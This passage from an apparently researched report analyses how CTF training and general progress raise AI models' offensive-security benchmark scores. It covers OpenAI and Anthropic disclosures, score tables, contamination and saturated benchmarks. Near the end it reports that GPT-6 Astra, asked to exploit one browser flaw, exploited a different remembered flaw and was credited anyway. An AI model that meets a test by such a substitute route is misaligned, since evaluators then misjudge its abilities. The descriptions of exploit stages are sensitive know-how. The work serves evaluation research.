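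| No hints | 0.88 (+0.78) | 0.08 (+0.01) | 0.03 (−0.01) |
| Hints, then none | 0.90 (+0.80) | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.19 (+0.15) |

The gains in the first column are probably too large. They imply a starting score of 0.10, which is the untrained model's result on all 50 test challenges. But according to the paper, the results after training come from the easy subset, and its introduction reports an improvement from 0.35 to 0.88. If 0.35 is the untrained model's score on the easy subset, the gain on that subset is 0.53.

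Even a gain of 0.53 is weak evidence that the model can break an unfamiliar type of cipher, because the gain was measured within the task family.

The picoCTF test may have been too restrictive to show how much the model had learned. Of the 120 challenges, 95 come with files, such as programs or images, that the agent couldn't process efficiently. If it could realistically solve only the other 25, the highest possible score was about 0.21, and the two better versions nearly reached it. The baseline is also uncertain, because it is given as 0.10 in the text but the gains in the table imply 0.07.

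The results for the version without hints show that a model's score on generated challenges can be a poor predictor of its score on challenges outside that family. On generated challenges, this version scored within 0.02 of the other two and was the most consistent, succeeding in at least five of eight attempts on 24% of the challenges, compared with 14% for the others. But on picoCTF it gained about one challenge, while the others gained about 13.

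### Holding out whole techniques

A stricter test keeps entire techniques out of training. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) generated challenges that hide a flag in a Linux system. In one, the flag is in an "extended attribute", a label that the system stores with a file but outside its contents. Searching the file's text doesn't find the flag, but a single command, `getfattr`, reads the label.

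Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the hiding places. A program then checked that no readable copy of the flag remained on the disk and that the proposed recovery commands worked in a fresh directory. The final library has 155 techniques, each with a solution of one to five commands. The tasks are closer to forensics than to breaking into a system, because the solver generally has to know where Linux can store information, and has no software flaw to exploit.

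The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 40 batches of 64 attempts. They put eight flags in each container so that a group of attempts at the same container would seldom all find the same number. The reward was 15 points per flag by default, minus one point for each turn and one for each wrong submission. They set aside 15 techniques for the test and built 15 new containers for each, 225 in all.

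One run started from the unmodified model. In the other, the model first imitated 492 successful trajectories by Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers intended this step only as practice with the output format and tool calls. They tested on the held-out techniques, InterCode-CTF, and 60 everyday file-system tasks from a related benchmark, InterCode-Bash.

| Model | Held-out techniques | InterCode-CTF | InterCode-Bash, mean reward |
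|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6% | 23% | 0.536 |
| GRPO only | 27.6% | 32% | 0.581 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 43.6% | 23% | 0.469 |

In both runs, the model improved on techniques it had never practised, so it learned more than a list of hiding places. It may have learned to search more systematically, or it may have become familiar with the containers, which came from the same template in training and testing.

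The run with the higher score inside the family did worse on both outside tests. It gained 32 points on held-out techniques but nothing on InterCode-CTF, and its InterCode-Bash reward fell below that of the untrained model. The two scores quoted together in the paper's abstract, 43.6% on held-out techniques and 32 out of 100 on InterCode-CTF, come from different runs. Bradway and colleagues did not isolate what the model learned from the imitation stage. They advise others to treat such format practice as part of the experiment instead of a routine preliminary.

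Each version ran only once, and the gain of nine InterCode-CTF tasks is about 1.4 times its standard error, so most of it could be chance. The largest improvement in any category was in forensics, from one task to six out of 15. That fits the training material, but it could also be partly chance, because it is the largest of several changes and is based on few tasks.

The two experiments that used Qwen3-8B show how much the scaffold affects scores. The untrained model solved 23% of InterCode-CTF in Bradway and colleagues' experiment and 41.8% in Zhuo and colleagues'. Zhuo and colleagues left out nine tasks they couldn't set up, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Their agent also had twice as many turns and more specialised tools. These differences in testing changed the score by more than either group's training did at this model size, so gains are comparable only when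 the scaffold stays the same.

### Training on the benchmark itself

Training and test tasks overlap most when they are the same. *CyAgent*, a Stanford student project by Li, tried this by applying RL directly to tasks from Cybench. It used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model about a tenth the size of the largest in CTF-Dojo.

Li began with the first subtask of a forensics challenge. After three hours and about 80 attempts, the model had earned no reward. Li rewrote the prompt to tell the model to answer as soon as it had the information, then trained for eight more hours. About 350 more attempts also scored zero, and two other Cybench tasks gave the same result. If the model had succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of no success in 350 attempts would have been about 3%.

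Because the reward was zero every time, RL had no successful behaviour to reinforce. Li found that the model often ran all the commands it needed, but then ran another command or changed direction instead of giving the answer. Only the final answer earned a reward, so a small reward for progress might have helped.

Access to the test questions therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, at least when RL has to find the answers by trial. Imitating a known solution or starting with a model that sometimes succeeds would avoid this problem. In the other experiments, Zhuo and colleagues produced early successes by using stronger teachers and writeups, Muzsai and colleagues by training on easy ciphers, and Bradway and colleagues by planting several flags at once. These choices also affect what the model practises, which may be one reason models with similar scores within a task family can perform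 differently on other tasks.

### How far the gains carry

Research on other kinds of agent shows the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests. The blog post *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Agentic RL* describes how Mehta, Ritchie, Panavas and Chen (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, search and terminals. RL alone had failed because the base model earned too few rewards, so they used supervised fine-tuning first. According to the post, the trained model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks of the same kind and between 2.8 and 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks, none of which was a CTF benchmark.

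| Training | Gain inside the task family | Gain on outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random-Crypto, hints throughout | +80 points as reported, perhaps about 55 | +11 on picoCTF |
| Random-Crypto, no hints | +78 as reported, perhaps 53 | +1 on picoCTF |
| unix-ctf, GRPO only | +16 | +9 on InterCode-CTF |
| unix-ctf, imitation then GRPO | +32 | 0 on InterCode-CTF |
| Office tasks | +17 | +3 to +10 on five benchmarks |

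The tests differ in difficulty, so the ratio between the columns doesn't measure how much skill transferred. But the outside gain is smaller than the inside gain in every row, and in both pairs of CTF runs, the size of the inside gain is a poor predictor of the outside gain. Together with the InterCode-CTF result from CTF-Dojo, this is reasonable evidence that practice on one CTF collection can improve scores on another, though the size of the improvement has to be measured each time.

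It is much less clear how much of that improvement has to do with security. In the office experiment, the training set contained no software engineering tasks, but the model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. According to the blog post, the model had become better at keeping track of the original goal and at checking and finishing its work. Those habits would also help with CTF challenges, and Li's model lacked the last of them.

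An experiment needs a control group to separate security skill from general practice at being an agent. Suppose someone trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on 486 successful software engineering trajectories, recorded in the same scaffold as CTF-Dojo, and its average CTF score rose from 22% to 29%. Then about seven of CTF-Dojo's ten points could have come from general practice, and security skill would have to explain only the other three. Zhuo and colleagues state that training centred on ordinary code transfers poorly to security tasks, but they did not run this comparison. Neither did Muzsai and colleagues or Bradway and colleagues.

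These experiments also test models only on puzzles and exercises. They measure dC, the change in CTF score, but not dR, the change in success against real targets, so they cannot provide the ratio t that an evaluator needs to correct a prediction. Suitable tests already existed when Zhuo and colleagues wrote their paper. Their comparison of CTF-Dojo with other environments includes CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Running the 32B model on such a set before and after training would have given a first estimate of t, although a model of that size might have solved too few tasks to show a difference.

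These results are difficult to extrapolate to frontier models. With CTF-Dojo's data, the 32B model gained 9.9 points and the two smaller models gained 5.6 each, but with Cyber-Zero's data, size made little difference: the gains were 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points from the smallest model to the largest. Frontier models are also less likely to invent an answer before running their code, and they already score near the top of these benchmarks, so CTF training has less of this behavior to correct and less room to raise their scores.

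The training method may also differ. CTF-Dojo's 32B student scored close to the better of its two teachers, which averaged 30.3% on the same tests. A frontier developer doesn't have a much stronger model to imitate, so it has to rely more on its own model's successes. The closest public experiment to this, by Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss, brought no clear gain on professional challenges.

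## What developers disclose about cyber training, and how their models compare

Outsiders cannot test a frontier developer's models before and after CTF training, so they have to rely on the developer's statements about training and on the scores of successive models. OpenAI has announced that it now trains models to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has said that it did not deliberately train one of its strongest models on security tasks.

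### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published in February, describes this coding model as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Seven weeks earlier, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) still described the growing security skills of OpenAI's models as a by-product of general progress. OpenAI also wrote that December that it was investing in strengthening its models for defensive security tasks, so the new training may already have been under way.

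The February announcement doesn't rule out that earlier models had practised on CTF challenges, because identifying a vulnerability is different from capturing a flag. A model identifies a vulnerability when it notices, say, that a program copies data into a space too small to hold it. To capture a flag, it usually has to exploit the weakness too, and a challenge like Night Porter contains no faulty software at all. OpenAI's researchers knew how to arrange CTF practice, as Wallace and colleagues had shown with gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex practised on puzzles, real code or both.

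### OpenAI's CTF scores

OpenAI published CTF percentages for two models in December 2025 and for three more in February 2026.

| Model | Published in December 2025 | Published in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 77.6% |

OpenAI's own descriptions contradict the apparent fall that follows the initial leap in the table, and they cast doubt on the recovery after it. In December the company reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had brought a third sharp rise on one of its core security tests, the professional CTF set, after those of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That is inconsistent with a drop from 76% to 67.4% on the same measure. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published on the same day as the 77.6% figure, OpenAI reported that the model had only matched GPT-5.2-Codex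 on professional challenges.

The set of challenges probably stayed the same. OpenAI last reported rebuilding it in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and the system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex describe the same selection rules and pass@12 scoring in almost the same words. But neither description lists the challenges or gives their number, so outsiders can't confirm this.

A difference in scoring would explain the conflict better. OpenAI didn't state in its February announcement how many attempts each model had. If it counted single attempts, a model that used to solve a challenge in 4 of 16 attempts and now solves it in 8 of 16 would have doubled its pass@1 from 0.25 to 0.5, while its pass@12 was already above 0.999. GPT-5.3-Codex could then have gained ten points in the announcement and nothing in the system card by solving the same challenges more reliably. The announcement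 may also have included easier challenges. In either case, the 77.6% and the 76% aren't comparable, so the difference between them can't be used to measure the effect of vulnerability training.

The 27% and 76% figures appear to be comparable, although the test conditions changed between them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use compaction, which means that when its context window (the text it can take in at once) is full, the model condenses the record of its work and continues in a new window. OpenAI let it use up to ten context windows and named its ability to sustain long tasks as one of the main causes of its better security results.

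Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, found no such improvement. It ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 41 challenges without making full use of compaction. The model solved 26, while GPT-5 had solved 29. Irregular's challenges were different from OpenAI's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compaction. OpenAI could isolate it by running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own challenges with a single context window.

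An attacker who uses the same software also benefits from longer attempts, so this part of the gain is useful outside the test. But it doesn't require the model to know more about security or to have practised on CTFs. Security knowledge and CTF practice may therefore explain less of the rise from 27% to 76% than they seem to.

### Scores before and after the vulnerability training

In OpenAI's disclosures, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex come closest to a before-and-after pair. OpenAI says it directly trained only the newer model to identify vulnerabilities.

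| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading defences | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular, attacks on simulated networks | 68% | 86% |
| OpenAI's cyber range, scenarios solved at least once | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 64.0% | 77.3% |
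| OSWorld-Verified, operating a desktop computer | 38.2% | 64.7% |

Scores on the two tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities changed by only three points each, one up and one down, although training in identifying vulnerabilities should affect those tests first. The large gains came in long operations across simulated networks and in ordinary computer use. GPT-5.2, the general-purpose model, scored higher than either Codex model on Irregular's vulnerability challenges (80%) and network attacks (100%).

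One scenario in the cyber range does suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex is better than earlier models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out its flaw and exploit it. It succeeded without the memory addresses that earlier models had needed OpenAI to provide.

The training could have worked without raising scores on the other vulnerability tests, for several reasons. CVE-Bench left little room for improvement above 87%. Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software with web search but ran the older ones in its own software, so the change of software could explain a small loss. The training may also have focused on reading source code, which OpenAI withheld from the models on CVE-Bench.

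OpenAI's professional CTF score did not change between the two models, so comparing them provides no evidence that the disclosed training inflated it. Performance on simulated networks improved, but there is little reason to attribute this to the training, because performance on tasks unrelated to security improved by similar amounts.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any security skill the model shows probably comes from general improvements.

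Because of where Anthropic places the word "deliberately", its wording is compatible with security tasks turning up in the general training mix. Deliberately keeping them out would have required searching the training tasks for security problems and removing them, which Anthropic doesn't claim to have done. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Eduard Kovacs reported that the company had avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks, which makes the omission sound more active than it does in the card.

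General coding practice can easily include some security work. In a programming exercise, the model may have to repair a function that accepts unsafe input, and in a command-line exercise, it may have to recover data from a damaged file. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Opus 5 but does not identify those models. If a model with stronger security skills generated some of that data, Opus 5 could have learned from it as CTF-Dojo's student models learned from their teachers, without anyone intending to train it on security.

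Anthropic's public account of its Mythos models, which have the strongest security skills of any it has reported, is less complete. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. That statement is looser than the one about Opus 5, because a developer can train a model on some security tasks without aiming for the abilities that result.

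Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Mythos 5, was published in June and also covers Claude Fable 5. It describes the training data in almost the same words as the Opus 5 card, but its introduction to the security tests doesn't include the disclaimer that Anthropic placed there for Opus 5. Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 on security tasks, or it may have seen no reason to comment.

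### What the disclosures leave out

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't identify the tasks used in the new training, and the training sections of Anthropic's two cards mention only broad types of data, such as "public and private datasets". None of them compares the training tasks with security tests, so readers can't tell whether the overlap consists of identical challenges, a shared skill, or something in between.

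Contamination is a pressing concern for OpenAI's CTF test because the company builds the test from publicly available challenges, and players may have published solutions to many of them. In the same system card, OpenAI says a biology test is uncontaminated because the company created it with a partner and never published it, but it gives no such assurance for the CTF challenges.

More detailed disclosure is possible. Wallace and colleagues documented their training challenges and their precautions against overlap, but they were describing an experiment, while the announcements accompany commercial products. Developers also commonly say nothing about overlap in areas well beyond security, as the survey by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues showed.

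Anthropic has made one disclosure of the kind needed for security tests, but it concerns ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual reasoning puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that the model had been trained only on the public training set. The company later corrected this to say that it had mixed the public training and test puzzles together and trained on a new split of the combined set. The reported score came from a separate, semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained the model.

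Readers of the corrected card know that the model had practised the format but had not seen the test puzzles. A similar note about CTFs would let readers distinguish practice from contamination. The correction also shows that a developer can be mistaken about its own training data. A statement that a model had no deliberate security training depends on the same kind of internal records.

### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

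Anthropic's cards allow a closer comparison than OpenAI's because they give scores for several models on the same tests. Opus 5 succeeds Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is a more powerful model that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5, its public version, is the same model with added safeguards, which Anthropic switched off for these tests.

Three of the tests use real software. ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and earns a "capability flag" for each of 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Unlike CTF flags, these mark partial progress. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after the Google project that supplies its programs, the model has to find a flaw without hints about where to look. It gets a low score for a crash that violates memory safety and the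 full score for taking over the program's flow of execution. In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found and tries to turn one into a working exploit.

The fourth test, CyScenarioBench, is a private set of challenges by Irregular in which the model has to plan and carry out an attack in many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of them.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
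|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mean flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with the full score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
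| CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 closed about 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. It closed 87% of the gap on ExploitBench's mean score, 55% on complete Firefox exploits, 41% on CyScenarioBench, and 31% on complete OSS-Fuzz exploits.

One figure in the table differs between two of Anthropic's cards. In June the company reported that Opus 4.8 had scored on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, and in July it gave 38.5%. The two numbers add up to 100, so one of them is probably the failure rate, reported by mistake as the success rate. The news article *Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking* gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model failed to score, which supports the July figure. If the June figure is right, Opus 5 improved by 18 points on this measure instead of 41, but the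 other measures still show a large gain.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scored similarly on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from a description. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1% of the flaws and Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%, although Mythos 5 produced ten times as many complete Firefox exploits. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Opus 5 card as saturated. It had already stopped running Cybench, on which Mythos Preview had scored 100%, according to Digital Watch.

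AISI tested early versions of these models on its cyber ranges, and its findings appear in the two cards. It concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10. That difference is about one standard error, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 is better. On a similar network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model finished an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

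Comparisons between developers are less reliable because the testing software can favour one model. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the benchmark's standard software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 flags and Mythos Preview averaged 9.90. The news article on Opus 4.8 also describes a trial by the Berkeley group RDI, which gave each model its own developer's coding agent. GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits and Mythos 157, a much smaller gap, and GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12 on flaws in the operating system's core. The trial used different flaws as well as different software, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the smaller gap.

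### Gains without deliberate cyber training

The comparison suggests that a model can become much better at attacking software without deliberate security training. Opus 5 produced 131 complete exploits in 250 Firefox attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8, and 99 on ExploitBench, compared with 2. These differences are far too large to be chance, even though repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent.

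The inference depends only on Anthropic's statement being true of Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 had more security training than Opus 5, the improvement would be even harder to attribute to that kind of training, unless Opus 5 inherited its effects. Anthropic calls Opus 5 an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and doesn't explain how much of Opus 4.8 it reused.

Anthropic's explanation is general improvement, which fits its other results. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the company's tests of general ability, and improved most at programming, operating a computer and long professional tasks. Writing an exploit draws on similar abilities, because the model has to read unfamiliar code, form an idea of what the program is doing, test that idea and keep going after many failures.

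The most serious rival explanation for Opus 5's gain is that its training included security tasks incidentally. A large collection of coding tasks could contain thousands of security problems, even if nobody chose them for being security problems. Training on them would then explain part of the gain, even though Anthropic's statement was accurate. Anthropic would have to count the security tasks in its training data to settle this.

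Differences in testing are a smaller concern. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised ExploitBench's time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that models working at high effort would not run out of time before using all their turns. It mentions no such change in the June card, which lists the same score of 5.56 for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic carried that score over from a run with the shorter limit, Opus 5 had an advantage. But a longer time limit on ExploitBench can't explain the gain on Firefox.

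This result is a reason not to attribute every steep rise in CTF scores to CTF training. OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76% also came before the first model it directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account is right, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 could help estimate the slope b, which requires models without CTF training. But the estimate also requires a CTF score for each model, and Cybench can no longer distinguish the two.

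### The remaining gap to Mythos 5

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but worse at exploiting them. The most direct evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, where the two models found something on nearly the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 took full control of 13 targets and Opus 5 of only four. These numbers are small, and if the models were equally good at exploitation, a split of 17 successes at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 20.

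The Firefox results are stronger evidence about exploitation, but they don't measure how well a model can find flaws, because it receives the crashes at the start. Of the attempts in which a model gained partial control of the program, Opus 4.8 turned 13% into complete exploits, Opus 5 60% and Mythos 5 98%. A model may use any of the crashes it is given, so the 221 successes of Mythos 5 could depend on a much smaller number of flaws that it had learned to recognise as promising. The test also leaves out the sandbox that would contain such an attack in a real browser.

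Opus 5 also trailed by 13 points on CyScenarioBench, which measures planning and coordination, so exploitation doesn't explain the whole gap. But the benchmark has only nine challenges, so 13 points is a little more than one challenge and may not mean much. AISI found the two models similarly capable at attacking small networks, where the weaknesses are mostly outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get far into such a network without writing a difficult exploit, which may be why Opus 5 did about as well there.

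Targeted training is one possible reason for Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 in writing exploits. Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests, and sometimes ahead. If security skill came only from general ability, Opus 5 should be about as good at writing exploits too. Because the gap appears mainly in that skill, it looks like the effect of training on it.

But Mythos Preview is a counterexample, if Digital Watch describes its training correctly. It produced complete exploits in 70.8% of Firefox attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and got the full score on 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, one fewer than Mythos 5. Explicit security training therefore doesn't seem necessary for most of the lead, though it could have contributed to the later rise from 70.8% to 88.4%. The ExploitBench results fit this less well, because Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, with 10.14 flags to 9.90.

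Mythos 5 may also be a larger model than Opus 5. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and cheaper models are often smaller. A larger model might keep track of more details of a program's memory at once, or recover better when an approach fails. Mythos 5 also seems to make better use of extra time. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six.

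Results in biology give some support to the idea that Mythos 5's advantage in security has a general cause. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge and slightly beat it on some, but the company judged Mythos 5 stronger in that field too, based on further evidence. Security training can't explain that difference. A general advantage on the hardest problems would explain both cases if most automated tests failed to capture it. Part of that advantage in security could have come from more or better reinforcement learning on ordinary coding.

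The evidence slightly favours a general cause for most of the gap, but it depends heavily on a second-hand account of one model's training.

### Why this is no controlled experiment

Comparing Anthropic's three models doesn't isolate the effect of security training, because the models also differ in their other training data and probably in size. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which of them were trained on the others' output. AISI tested early versions of the models, while Anthropic tested later ones. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, and it has an interest in how its models appear.

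Even the way a test handles early stopping can affect the comparison. In one version of ExploitBench, a model is prompted to continue if it stops before it has a complete exploit. This raised Opus 5's mean score by 0.52 flags, from 9.62 to 10.14. In the June card, the same prompt raised Mythos 5's score by 0.31. Scores without the prompt would overstate the difference between the two models' capabilities.

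A developer could answer the question much more directly with the kind of control group that the open-weight experiments lacked. It would train one copy of a model on security tasks and another, for the same length of time, on programming tasks it had screened for security problems. It would then test both copies on new CTF challenges and on real software such as V8 and Firefox. If the first copy gained 20 points more than the second on CTFs but five points more on real software, t for that training would be 5/20, or 0.25. The developer could publish that figure without revealing any training tasks.

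## Altered, new and private challenges

Comparing the strongest models became harder because, by 2026, they had saturated most public security tests.

### How the public tests ran out

On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 0.89, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.96, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both had 1.00. According to *Section 3*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits. The perfect scores therefore don't cover the other five.

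Accounts of the Opus 4.6 result conflict. The website AI World reports roughly 100% on pass@30, which would be a much weaker result than the same score on pass@1. Anthropic appears to have run each challenge 30 times to estimate pass@1, so the website may have mistaken the number of attempts for part of the metric. Anthropic says it had already declared Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 card.

Anthropic also retired CyberGym, which stopped clearly separating the company's models while their scores were still around 80%. OpenAI has since retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, two of its tests for the High level, because they were saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

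Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too close to the maximum to show it. When Anthropic published its first results for Mythos Preview, it had found no public exploit benchmark difficult enough for the model.

Some of the old tests may also have been easy to prepare for. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. If the company's claim about its own product is accurate, a high score on those benchmarks could result from a month's preparation.

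When models solve every challenge, their scores also can't be used to distinguish memory from skill. Suppose one model remembers the solutions to 30 of 35 challenges and works out the other five, while another works out all 35. Both score 100%. The usual check for memorisation compares a model's results on challenges it may have seen with its results on challenges it can't have seen, such as the 2022 and 2023 CSAW finals for Claude 3. This check doesn't work if the model solves everything in both groups, because the difference is then zero whether it remembered the solutions or worked them out.

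A replacement test therefore has to be both unfamiliar and difficult, and many have only one of these properties.

### Rewriting the same challenge

The easiest way to make an unfamiliar challenge is to change how an old one looks. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does. It produces 23 new versions of each challenge, and the same attack works on all of them.

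Dynastic, one of the Cybench challenges they used, comes with a short program that encrypts a message by moving each letter along the alphabet according to its position. The first letter stays where it is, the next moves one place, and so on. Evolve-CTF can change such a program in several ways:

- It renames the variables and functions, for example with random strings in several languages.
- It inserts loops, conditions or functions that have no effect on the result.
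- It adds misleading or meaningless comments.
- It passes the program through PyObfuscator, a separate tool that encrypts the text in the code and compresses the whole program.

The tool then runs the known solution to check that the new version is still solvable.

Honarvar and colleagues rewrote 14 challenges from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Some models ran with more than one reasoning setting, making 13 configurations in total. Each configuration made five attempts at every version of each challenge, so each percentage below comes from 1,040 attempts.

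| Version of the challenge | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0% |
| The same additions, plus renaming | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated with PyObfuscator | 28.4% |

The original score is high because the researchers chose challenges that slightly older models could already solve reliably. Renaming made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on familiar names in the code.

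The larger drops mainly show that the rewritten code took more work. The models made almost twice as many tool calls when the researchers combined the additions as they did on the originals (8,776 compared with 4,440). Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. A 42-point drop therefore does not mean that the models had memorised 42% of the solutions. A larger token budget might recover much of the loss, but Honarvar and colleagues could not afford to test this.

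The experiment gives some evidence that the models were not simply recalling flags. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour presumably leaves its flag unchanged, so a model that had memorised the flag could submit it however the code looked. Three of the 16 challenges only require running the program, and the models solved these easily in every version. If they solved them every time, their success rate on the other 13 fell from about 98% to about 12% under obfuscation. Few of the original successes can then have come from recognising a challenge's description and remembering its flag. It is harder to rule out that the models recognised the code, because obfuscation would prevent that too.

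Rewriting a challenge removes only its textual match with the training data. A writeup of the original still helps because the attack is the same. A model trained on a solution to Dynastic can still undo a shift that grows with each letter, whatever the variables are called. CTF-Dojo varied the container around the code and, where possible, the flag. A test that combined both methods would also prevent a model from passing by recalling the flag, but the model could still use an attack it had learned from a writeup.

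### Vulnerabilities newer than the training data

An evaluator can also use material that appeared after the model's training data ended, so that the model cannot have trained on a published solution. OpenAI did this when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one level above High.

The starting point was ExploitBench, which also supplied some of the Anthropic scores discussed earlier. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley published it in May 2026, and, as Kummer explains in *ExploitBench*, they wanted to measure how far a model gets after it has found a crash. Its 16 capability flags form five tiers:

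1. The model reaches the faulty code in Chrome's V8 engine.
2. It triggers a crash or some other visible error.
3. It gains limited control inside V8, such as learning where an object is in memory or forging a false one.
4. It reads and writes memory anywhere in the process.
5. It takes over the program's flow of execution and runs code of its own choosing.

The model receives the vulnerable engine, its patch, a short description of the flaw and the usual debugging tools, but no example that triggers the flaw. OpenAI pools the flags from five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any attempt ends in running arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

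OpenAI warned that Astra's result might be inflated because the model had learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra received the details of a flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its own code. An attacker could do the same to someone with an outdated browser, so this knowledge is dangerous in itself. But the benchmark credited Astra with exploiting the original flaw. To prevent this, ExploitGym, another benchmark OpenAI used, has a separate agent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

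OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, reports that the company built a second version of the evaluation because of concerns about contamination. This version uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The rates appear in the release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| | Public ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
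|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Measure | Share of capability flags, pooled over five attempts | Rate of running arbitrary code |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |

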